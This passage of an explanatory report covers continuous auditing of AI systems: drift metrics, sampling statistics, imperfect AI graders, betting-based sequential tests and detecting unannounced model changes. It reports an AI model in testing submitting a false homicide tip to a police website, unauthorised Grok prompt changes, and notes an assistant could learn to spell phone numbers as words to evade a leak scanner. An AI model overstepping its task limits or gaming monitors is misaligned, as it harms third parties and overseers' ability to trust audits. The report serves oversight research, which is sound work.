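The company measures drift with the Population Stability Index. Software divides the data into categories and compares each category's share in the training data with its share now. If *e* is the old share and *a* is the new one, the category contributes (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the index is the sum of these contributions. It is zero when the shares haven't changed. Suppose discounted goods made up half of sales in the training data and now make up three quarters. Discounted goods contribute 0.25 × ln(1.5), or about 0.10, and full-price goods contribute −0.25 × ln(0.5), or about 0.17.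 The total is about 0.27, which happens to match the reading in ETSI's example.

| | Support assistant | Sales forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| What the software measures | Personal data in outputs and logs | Change in the data since training |
| When it measures | Weekly and at each deployment | Daily and at each deployment |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 0.20 |
| Reading | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| Status | Conformant | Non-conformant (temporary) |
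| How long the company keeps the evidence | 180 days | 365 days |

The failed report, dated 7 August, shows that the index had been too high for three days in a row. It sets a deadline of 15 August for the company to retrain the model on recent data and correct how it processes that data. This is more useful to a customer than a failing grade alone, because it includes the planned fix and its deadline. The shop still has to decide whether to rely on the forecasts in the meantime.

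The scan for personal data is an output audit, but the drift check examines the data going into the model. The drift check can therefore fail while the forecasts are still accurate, or pass while they are getting worse for some other reason. A shop owner who cares about accuracy would also want to compare last week's forecasts with last week's sales.

### What starts an audit and who judges the result

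ETSI's procedure has two kinds of trigger. Some are planned, such as a calendar date or the release of an update. Others respond to problems, such as a fall in performance, drift in the data or a security anomaly. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that every trigger starts the same sequence of measurement, comparison and reporting.

These triggers work best when the company controls its own model. If the bank's provider replaces the model behind the chatbot without telling anyone, no deployment check begins, because the bank has deployed nothing new. ETSI's answer is to link audits, so that a supplier can share its audit results through a software interface and the customer can use them automatically in its own audit. This helps only if the supplier agrees to it and reports its changes promptly.

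After each round, the results can follow one of three paths. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report, records the status and announces it. In a third-party assessment, the provider gives the report and the underlying evidence to an independent body, which reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body examines a report from either type of assessment and decides whether to issue, keep or withdraw a certificate. ETSI also envisages a "living certificate" that software could renew or revoke as new evidence arrives.

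*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a similar arrangement in which outside auditors receive standardised data through a single interface. The institute expects traditional audits every six to twelve months. Continuous access would let auditors notice a problem long before the next one, though they would still depend on what the company sends.

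### When the audited company writes the test

On all three paths, the audited company defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and thresholds, maintains the measuring equipment and runs the measurements. An outside body may check and accept these choices, but under the specification it works from evidence the company provides. This arrangement is practical because the company knows its system best and an outsider would struggle to install scanners inside the company's servers. However, it also gives the company many chances to make the test easier.

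One clause of the specification requires every identified risk to have a requirement or some action to reduce it, but under a later clause, a risk that the company accepts "is not part of the assessment". A customer who reads only the final report would see a list of passed requirements and might never learn which risks the company had accepted.

Companies also have some discretion over thresholds, though ETSI requires them to justify each one by the system's intended use and level of risk. In the support assistant example, the requirement is no clear-text personal data, yet the threshold allows up to 0.5 percent. The specification gives two reasons for this. Zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and the engineering team had documented 0.5 percent as an acceptable level of risk. But an allowance for false alarms should depend on how often the scanner is wrong, while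 an acceptable number of real leaks should depend on the harm they do to customers. Because one threshold covers both, a reading of 0.3 percent could mean no leaks at all or three in every thousand items.

A metric known in advance can also become a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law. People who are judged by a number find ways to improve it, whether or not they improve what it was supposed to measure. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the assistant produces 10,000 summaries and replies in a week, and 100 of them contain personal data. The rate is 1 percent, and the assistant fails. An engineer then turns on more detailed logging for unrelated reasons, which adds 15,000 log entries with no personal data in them. Because the metric counts outputs and log entries together, the rate falls to 100 in 25,000, or 0.4 percent, and the assistant passes even though it leaks as much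 personal data as before.

Changing the scanner can have the same effect. If the company switches to one that raises fewer false alarms but misses more real leaks, the reading will fall and the report will look better. Training the assistant against the scanner could be worse, because the assistant might learn to write phone numbers as words, which a search for digits would miss.

To keep audits independent, ETSI defines separate roles for the company and the auditor, bases results on measurements instead of opinions, offers the two paths that involve outsiders, and calls for open reporting. Separating the roles means little in a self-assessment, where the same company fills both. Accountants distinguish monitoring by managers from independent audit, and by that distinction a self-assessment is monitoring, however often it runs. Measurements can also reflect the biases of the people who decide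 what to measure.

The specification's stronger answer is traceability: an auditor must be able to follow every result back through the metric and the risk to the original requirement, and the company must keep old versions of the documents. If the company raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1 percent just before a bad month, the record should show it. An auditor could also ask when the log entries began to outnumber the replies. Traceability cannot show that 0.5 percent was the right limit, since neither of the laws in the example contains that number.

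It also helps only those who can see the documents. In the example, the threshold is open but the company has marked the description of the scanner as confidential. ETSI says certification bodies should receive the test protocols, results and audit logs, while people affected by the system should receive public summaries.

An outside auditor could correct for some of this by drawing its own random sample from the full logs, running a different scanner on it, and counting replies separately from log entries. It could also send the assistant 200 support tickets from invented customers and look for their details in the summaries and logs. Because the auditor would know every invented name and number, it could measure how many leaks the company's scanner missed. As with rotating prompts, the auditor should change the names each time and make the tickets look like ordinary ones.

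### What internal monitoring caught late

Even a company with full access to its logs can take weeks to notice a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 5 August 2025 a fault began sending some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers, which made some answers worse. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. Users started complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September.

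The routing fault affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and reached 16 percent only in the worst hour of 31 August, two days after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) summarises the episode as faults that went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16 percent of requests at their peak. Both facts are right, but the routing fault was small for most of the time that monitoring failed to detect it.

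A small fault like this is hard to catch with test questions. If Anthropic had sent 300 test questions to the live system on 6 August, only two or three would have reached the wrong servers, and the answers might still have been acceptable. The company found that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server. An auditor who counted only requests would have seen a much smaller problem than one who counted users.

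Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, which made the bad answers hard to examine. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

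Anthropic was also late to discover an incident in the tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while preparing records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Stan (2026) reported it in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* the day after the company published its account in September.

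The company found the gap because it was preparing its records for someone else, so outside review can be useful even before the outsider reads anything. The company also had to have kept those records. Under the 180-day limit in ETSI's support assistant example, it would have deleted January's evidence before August.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from testing and internal work, including some on websites run by US government agencies. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In one, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model did this on 18 July, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found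 the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Measured to the day the police heard about it, the delay was 81 days. The test's instructions had barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or making purchases, but not from submitting forms. An automated check built from those instructions might therefore not have flagged the tip. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

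A delay like the one in Philadelphia can have two causes. A company may be slow to find an incident, in which case it needs better searches or longer records. Or it may find the incident quickly but be slow to tell anyone, which better monitoring will not fix. Outsiders can tell which happened only if the company publishes when the incident occurred, when it found out and when it told those affected. In its specification, ETSI asks companies to plan how often they update stakeholders, but it sets no deadline for telling outsiders that something has gone wrong.

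## Estimating failure rates and testing repeatedly

An auditor who finds three failures in 1,000 outputs has measured a failure rate of 0.3 percent in that sample. The rate across everything the system produces could be several times higher or lower, and the grader may have made mistakes. Repeating the test every week also gives the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm. Statisticians have methods for all three problems, but they depend on how the auditor chose the outputs.

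### From a sample to a failure rate

ETSI does not say how many items the software scanned to get the support assistant's reading of 0.3 percent, which passed because the limit was 0.5 percent. If the software found 3 leaks in 1,000 items, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.87 percent. Only about one sample in 40 would contain three leaks or fewer if the true rate were 0.87 percent, and only about one in 40 would contain three or more if it were 0.06 percent. At least 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

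Since the interval includes the 0.5 percent limit, the sample does not establish that the assistant meets it. An assistant that leaked data in 0.7 percent of items would pass about 30 percent of the time with samples of this size. Larger samples give narrower intervals.

| Items scanned | Leaks found | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.11% to 0.65% |
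| 5,000 | 15 | 0.17% to 0.49% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.20% to 0.43% |

The company would need about 4,800 items, with the same share of leaks, to bring the top of the interval below 0.5 percent. A common shortcut gives about 2,900, but it assumes the uncertainty is equal in both directions, which is a poor approximation when failures are rare. With 9 leaks in 2,900 items, the top of the interval is still 0.59 percent.

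The sample of 1,000 does not show that the assistant breaks the limit either, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares an audit's null hypothesis, which stands until there is strong enough evidence against it, to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes that the assistant complies would not reject that presumption over 3 leaks in 1,000, but a company that has to prove compliance could not do so with the same result. A regulator should therefore set both the limit and the burden of proof before the audit.

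The interval also assumes that the auditor drew the items at random and that one failure does not make another more likely. The second assumption is often false for logs, because one leaked phone number can appear in five entries from the same conversation. It can also be false when an auditor asks 100 questions ten times each. If a few questions fail nearly every time and the rest almost never do, the 1,000 answers provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the true uncertainty is much larger than the formula indicates.

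### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

If an auditor finds no failures, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. A system with failure rate *p* produces *n* clean outputs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean outputs, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. To show that it is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean outputs.

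Rare failures can still affect many people. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a fault affecting one message in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Small samples also make it hard to compare two safe-looking systems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests of a model before and after further training, in which 2,000 outputs per model typically contained no failures. By the rule of three, both models probably failed less than 0.15 percent of the time, but the further-trained model could have failed a hundred times more or less often than the original.

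One way around this is to forecast rare failures from less rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. They estimate this chance for each question in a test set, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

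They found that the extrapolation often follows a simple pattern. For example, the worst question in a typical hundred might get a dangerous answer one time in a million, or 10^−6, and the worst in a thousand one time in ten thousand, or 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 would get a dangerous answer about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A test of a thousand questions would probably have produced no dangerous answer, but the pattern predicts that somebody will get one soon after release.

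Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error, and for the single worst question this happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

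The forecasts assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test set, so they are of little use for predicting the effect of a new type of attack. They are also based on only ten questions, and a different test set could produce a different forecast. Most of the experiments used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which requires grey-box access.

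Other methods deliberately make the failure more common, then correct the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal computations to produce an unsafe version. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, the unsafe version might give 50 harmful answers in 500, each a thousand times less likely from the original. Each would count as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original would be 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

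Researchers have since improved on this. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report average gains of more than 800-fold for events rarer than one in ten million in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, though on fairly small models. Liu and colleagues avoid building an unsafe version of the model. They pause the model partway through its answers, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the answers' statistical weights to keep the final estimate unbiased.

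All three methods need white-box access, which outside auditors rarely have. They also estimate the failure rate for a given prompt, which may differ from the rate users experience. In one of Angell and colleagues' tests, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. An ordinary rewording of the question raised the chance to 19 percent. An auditor who precisely measures the failure rate for one wording may therefore badly misjudge the rate for the topic.

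### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The calculations so far treat every grade as correct. In large audits, the grader is often another language model. When failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real failures, as with the classifiers that search a provider's logs. These false alarms also distort the measured failure rate.

Suppose a chatbot fails 0.1 percent of the time, and a grader detects 90 percent of failures but also flags 0.3 percent of good answers. In 100,000 outputs, the grader catches 90 of the 100 failures and also flags about 300 of the 99,900 good answers. The auditor sees about 390 flags and reports a failure rate of 0.39 percent, nearly four times the true rate.

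If the auditor knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the reading:

true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of outputs the grader flags, *d* is the share of real failures it detects, and *f* is the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.0039 − 0.003) / (0.9 − 0.003) gives 0.1 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates.

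Missed failures can also change a verdict. If the scanner in ETSI's example never raises a false alarm but misses half the leaks, a measured rate of 0.3 percent means a true rate of 0.6 percent, which is over the limit.

The auditor has to estimate *d* and *f* by comparing the grader's decisions with people's, so these figures are uncertain too. If people check 1,000 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged three of them, the interval for *f* is 0.06 to 0.87 percent, the same as for 3 leaks in 1,000. The chatbot's corrected failure rate is about 0.37 percent if the lower figure is used, but the higher figure gives a rate below zero, which is impossible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval to publish with the corrected rate, and a way to choose examples for human checking that makes the interval narrower. *Bias and Uncertainty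 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when *d* and *f* are close together. The formula then divides by a number close to zero.

When failures are rare, it may be easier for people to check every flagged output. In the example, they would read 390 outputs and separate the 90 real failures from the 300 false alarms. The auditor would still need a collection of known failures to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

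### How accurate AI graders are

Most recent studies find that AI graders agree with people about 90 percent of the time, or somewhat more. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of how models handle everyday dangers, Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety judgments in 269 of 300 cases. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with two human annotators 95 and 96 percent of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Opus 4.7 had an easier task, because it only had to compare each answer with a written summary of the unsafe answer.

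However, a grader can be useless even when its agreement rate is high. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader judged whether models had described their own work accurately. It approved all 105 descriptions, including three inaccurate ones, so it agreed with the researchers in 102 cases (97 percent) but detected none of the failures. An audit report should therefore give *d* and *f* separately, since a single agreement figure is a poor guide to either when nearly all the outputs are good.

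Graders also err in different directions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an older grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a person on 855 answers from models with a memory of earlier tasks. The grader missed only 2 of 177 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 112 safe ones, so it would have reported a failure rate of 34 percent where the person found 21 percent. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, several graders had the opposite fault. One, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm until the researchers gave it examples, which reduced the ratio to about five to one. An auditor who changed graders between two rounds could easily mistake a difference between the graders for a change in the chatbot.

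The accuracy of AI graders also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are generally poor at finding safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at finding explicit harms such as violence. A bank that audits its chatbot's financial advice should therefore not rely on a grader's accuracy in a test about violence.

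Graders can also become less accurate as the world changes. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether academic references are real. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of genuine references from 2021 to 2023 and 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, because it tended to reject whatever it did not recognise. Claude Opus 4.7, which had more recent training data, wrongly flagged 7 percent of the newer ones. An audit of answers about current events could have the same problem, and the failure rate it measured would then rise even if the chatbot stayed the same.

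In everyday use, false alarms may be the bigger nuisance. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Once real failures had become rare, a false-positive rate of only 1 percent left analysts reading far more false alarms than real failures. The company made its graders less sensitive and used a set of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases. This makes sense for a team that wants to fix serious problems, but flag counts from before and after the change can't be compared.

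### Why repetition causes false alarms

A conventional test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. An auditor who runs 52 independent weekly tests on a sound system has about a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm during the year.

The simplest remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5 percent among the tests. Each weekly test then gets about 0.1 percent, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5 percent but makes real faults harder to detect. The auditor must also decide in advance how many tests to run, which is awkward for an audit with no planned end.

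Checking more often makes the problem worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined what it calls standard industry practice for monitoring an AI grader, which is to run a significance test at the 5 percent level on the most recent results every time a new one arrives. In simulations where nothing changed, this raised an alarm 75 percent of the time. When Li introduced a change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

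A team that gets so many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. Waiting for a fixed number of results avoids this, but a serious fault may stay in place for weeks after the evidence is clear.

### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test solves this problem by letting the auditor check the evidence after every output and stop once it is strong enough. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one from an imaginary game. A sceptic who thinks that a system is unfair starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it. The rules ensure that the sceptic cannot expect to make money if the system is fair, so a stake that grows large is evidence that the system is unfair.

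The same game can test whether a system's failure rate is within a limit. The wealth process tracks the auditor's stake after each output. A failure multiplies the stake by a number above 1, and a clean output multiplies it by a number slightly below 1. If the stake reaches 1/α, the auditor rejects the claim that the system meets the limit. Here α is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a 5 percent chance gives a threshold of 20.

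This stays valid each time the auditor checks the results because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game by choosing when to stop. If 100 auditors start with 1 each, test systems that meet the limit, and stop on reaching 20, their expected combined holdings never exceed 100. If more than five of them were expected to reach 20, those auditors alone would be expected to hold more than 100. So at most 5 percent can be expected to reach 20, however long they play. Ville's inequality is the general form of this result.

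For a limit of 0.5 percent, each failure could multiply the auditor's wealth by 4 and each clean output could multiply it by about 0.985. If the true rate is exactly 0.5 percent, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985, which is almost exactly 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is 2 percent, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of about 0.013 per output. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so at this average growth the auditor would reach the threshold after about 230 outputs. The actual number depends on luck, and three failures in the first 79 outputs or four in the first 171 would be enough.

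This bet size suits a true failure rate of about 2 percent, but at any rate below about 1.1 percent the stake will usually shrink, so a system that failed 0.8 percent of the time would break the limit and probably escape detection. Chugg and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting each bet based on earlier results, which the rules allow as long as the auditor sets the bet before seeing the next result.

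Another weakness is that the method is slow to detect a change after a long period with few failures. If the system produces 1,000 outputs with only three failures, the stake in this example falls to about 0.00002. If the true rate then rose to 2 percent, the auditor would need about 1,090 more outputs for the stake to reach 20, most of them just to recover the losses. Starting again from 1 each month would shorten the delay, but each restart has its own 5 percent chance of a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring after release as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a real change.

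An auditor may want to publish a failure rate as well as an alarm. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same mathematics to produce confidence intervals that remain valid no matter how often someone checks them.

### The experiments on fairness

Chugg and colleagues' test compares two groups, such as men and women who apply for loans. At each step the auditor receives one decision or score from each group, and the stake grows or shrinks with the difference between them. The number of steps needed depends mainly on the size of the gap between the groups, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of steps.

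The researchers trained models on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance so that the models treated two groups unequally, then compared betting with two versions of a conventional test. The first version, which tested each new batch without any correction, sometimes found the unfairness sooner than betting did, but with a very high rate of false alarms. The second divided the allowed 5 percent false-alarm rate among the batches, which controlled false alarms but slowed detection. Betting stayed within its false-alarm limit and was almost always the fastest method at any given false-alarm rate.

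In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. All the methods took longer to detect the unfairness, but betting still kept false alarms within its limit, while even the corrected conventional test's false alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10 percent. These models gave scores and yes-or-no decisions, which are easier to compare than a chatbot's replies.

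The basic test assumes that the auditor draws people at random from each group. An extended version allows some people to be more likely to be chosen than others, as long as everybody has some chance and the auditor knows each person's chance or can put limits on it. The test then gives more weight to results from people who were unlikely to be chosen. This would help an auditor who deliberately oversampled one region, but it would not work for donated conversations, because nobody knows how likely each user was to donate.

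### Testing whether behaviour has shifted

A fixed limit is useful when the auditor knows what failure rate is acceptable, but often the question is whether a system still behaves as it did when it was approved. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts betting to this question, using only black-box access.

The auditor sends each prompt to both the approved model and the current one. A scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, then bets on how the next pair of scores will differ. The stake does not grow if the two models behave alike, but if they differ, it starts to grow as the network learns the pattern.

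The auditor can also allow for small differences by setting a tolerance, ε. The test divides the stake by *e*^ε for each pair of answers, so the stake grows only if the network's winnings exceed this reduction. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε at 0.0038, the difference they measured when they changed only the sampling settings of the same model. Each pair then reduced the stake by about 0.4 percent before any winnings.

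The researchers removed the safety training from three open models in stages, producing ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 answers per test, they detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and they needed fewer answers to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. In a translation test, they distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

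The test assumes that prompts arrive independently from the same source, so an auditor who moves from easy prompts to hard ones could invalidate it. It also requires access to the approved model or a saved set of its answers, which is a problem when a provider retires models within a year. Even when the test is valid, it covers only the behaviour that the scoring program measures. If the program scores toxicity, a provider could replace the model with another that is equally toxic, and the test would not detect the change. Richter and colleagues warn that it may also miss very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears.

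### Auditing many streams at once

A chatbot may work well on average but badly for one group of users. The bank could divide its chatbot's answers into 50 streams, such as ten topics in five languages, and test each one. In simulations by Li, a fault confined to one topic never triggered an alarm when a single test combined all the topics, but separate tests for each topic could detect it with the same grading budget.

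Running 50 tests, one for each stream, raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeating a test every week does. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways of combining the stakes into one test of whether the system works properly on every stream. The table shows what each would require for 50 streams with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

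| Rule | When it raises an alarm | When it is fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Any one stake reaches 1,000 | A few streams are faulty |
| Average | The average of the 50 stakes reaches 20 | A few streams are faulty |
| Product | The 50 stakes multiplied together reach 20 | Most streams are faulty |
| Balanced | The mean of the average and the product reaches 20 | Close to the best rule in both cases |

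The average rule never raises an alarm later than the Bonferroni rule, because one stake of 1,000 among 50 brings the average to at least 20. Under the product rule, the combined stake grows quickly when most streams contain some evidence of a fault, but when only one does, losses on the others cancel that stream's winnings.

Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams with a 1 percent limit on false alarms. When about 1 percent of the streams were faulty, the product rule had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced rule was about as fast as the best of the others. When 75 percent were faulty, the product and balanced rules raised an alarm within about 50 steps and were clearly faster than the other two.

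They also tested a medical model that classifies images such as chest X-rays and mammograms. Its predictions were noticeably biased in eight of ten groups of images, and the product and balanced rules detected the bias first. The researchers then corrected the predictions for every group except images of the colon. With only that group still biased, the Bonferroni and average rules were fastest, and the balanced rule was close behind. An auditor who does not know how widespread a fault is should therefore probably use the balanced rule.

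These findings assume that the results within each stream are independent and come from an unchanging source, and that every stream supplies a new result at each step. A bank's chatbot would get far more questions about overdrafts in English than about mortgages in Welsh, so the auditor would have to wait for the slowest stream or send extra test prompts. The product rule also requires the streams to be independent of each other. If the auditor translates one question into five languages, the five answers may fail together, and multiplying the stakes would count much of the same evidence five times.

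An alarm from the combined test means that at least one stream is faulty, but it doesn't show which one. The auditor can investigate the highest-stakes streams first, but needs a further test with its own limit on false alarms before publicly naming a particular topic or language as faulty.

### When the grader changes

All these tests can raise a false alarm if the grader changes during the audit. An AI grader is often a rented model too, so its provider can change it without notice.

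Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. At regular intervals the AI grader scores one of these again, and a second betting test tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones. Because the answers are fixed, changes in the chatbot cannot affect this gap, so any shift in it must come from a change in the grader.

Li tried this with two real changes to the grader. When one version of Google's Gemini replaced another as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the chatbot. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. Timing caused most of the difficulty, because a stricter grader also lowers the chatbot's scores, and the first test may raise an alarm before the second has enough evidence.

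For this reason, Li's method waits for a set period after an alarm about the chatbot, and if the second test also raises an alarm in that time, it attributes the first alarm to the grader. This is sensible when only the chatbot or only the grader has changed. If a provider updates both in the same week, the method will attribute the alarm to the grader even if the chatbot has also become worse. The auditor would then need people to grade a fresh sample of the chatbot's answers.

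## Detecting unannounced changes to a model

Change detection tests whether the output distribution of the model behind an endpoint has changed. These methods detect almost any alteration, from a compressed model to a new sentence in the system prompt, so the auditor does not have to guess which behaviour an update will affect. The betting test for behavioural shift, by contrast, tracks one scored behaviour.

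### Three changes to Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three unannounced changes to its system prompt in 2025. In February, users reported that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to a single employee. xAI reversed it after the users' reports, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

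At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. xAI also said it was forming a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

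In July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Grok soon called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the three incidents and a bad update for the other, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

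Users noticed the altered Grok prompts because the results were conspicuous, but few would notice a prompt that made Grok slightly kinder to one politician. Publishing the prompts helps, but readers cannot tell from the text whether Grok is using them. Testing Grok's outputs can provide some evidence, as long as the auditor tests the right product. The altered prompts were in the version of Grok on X, so an auditor who used xAI's programming interface would probably have missed them.

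### Comparing two samples

To test for a change, the auditor sends the same prompts to an endpoint at two times, with the same settings, and saves both sets of answers. The first set comes from a distribution *P* and the second from a distribution *Q*. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*, and the auditor rejects it if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose the auditor has ten answers from March and ten from April, and has measured the difference between the two groups. A computer shuffles all 20 answers, splits them into two new groups of ten, and measures the difference again, repeating this 1,000 times. If the endpoint did not change between the two months, grouping the answers by month is no different from grouping them at random, so the real difference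 should be similar to the shuffled ones. If only 4 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is 0.004, and the endpoint has probably changed.

The main methods differ in what they collect and how they measure changes. The price of a year's monitoring varies by a factor of more than a thousand depending on these choices.

### Benchmarks and whole answers

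The most familiar method is to run the same benchmark on a model repeatedly and track its score. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in 2023, and a project called DailyBench later tried to do this continuously, running a set of standard benchmarks on five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is 25 cents per model per run, so the same schedule for 189 endpoints would cost $189 a day.

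A score also discards most of the information in the answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update, its score will be the same even if the wording of every answer has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. In their main experiments, the auditor picks 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia, and collects an average of ten answers to each. Software then lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It computes three averages: the matches between two old answers, between two new answers, and between an old answer and a new one. The difference between the two samples is

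(old with old) + (new with new) − 2 × (old with new)

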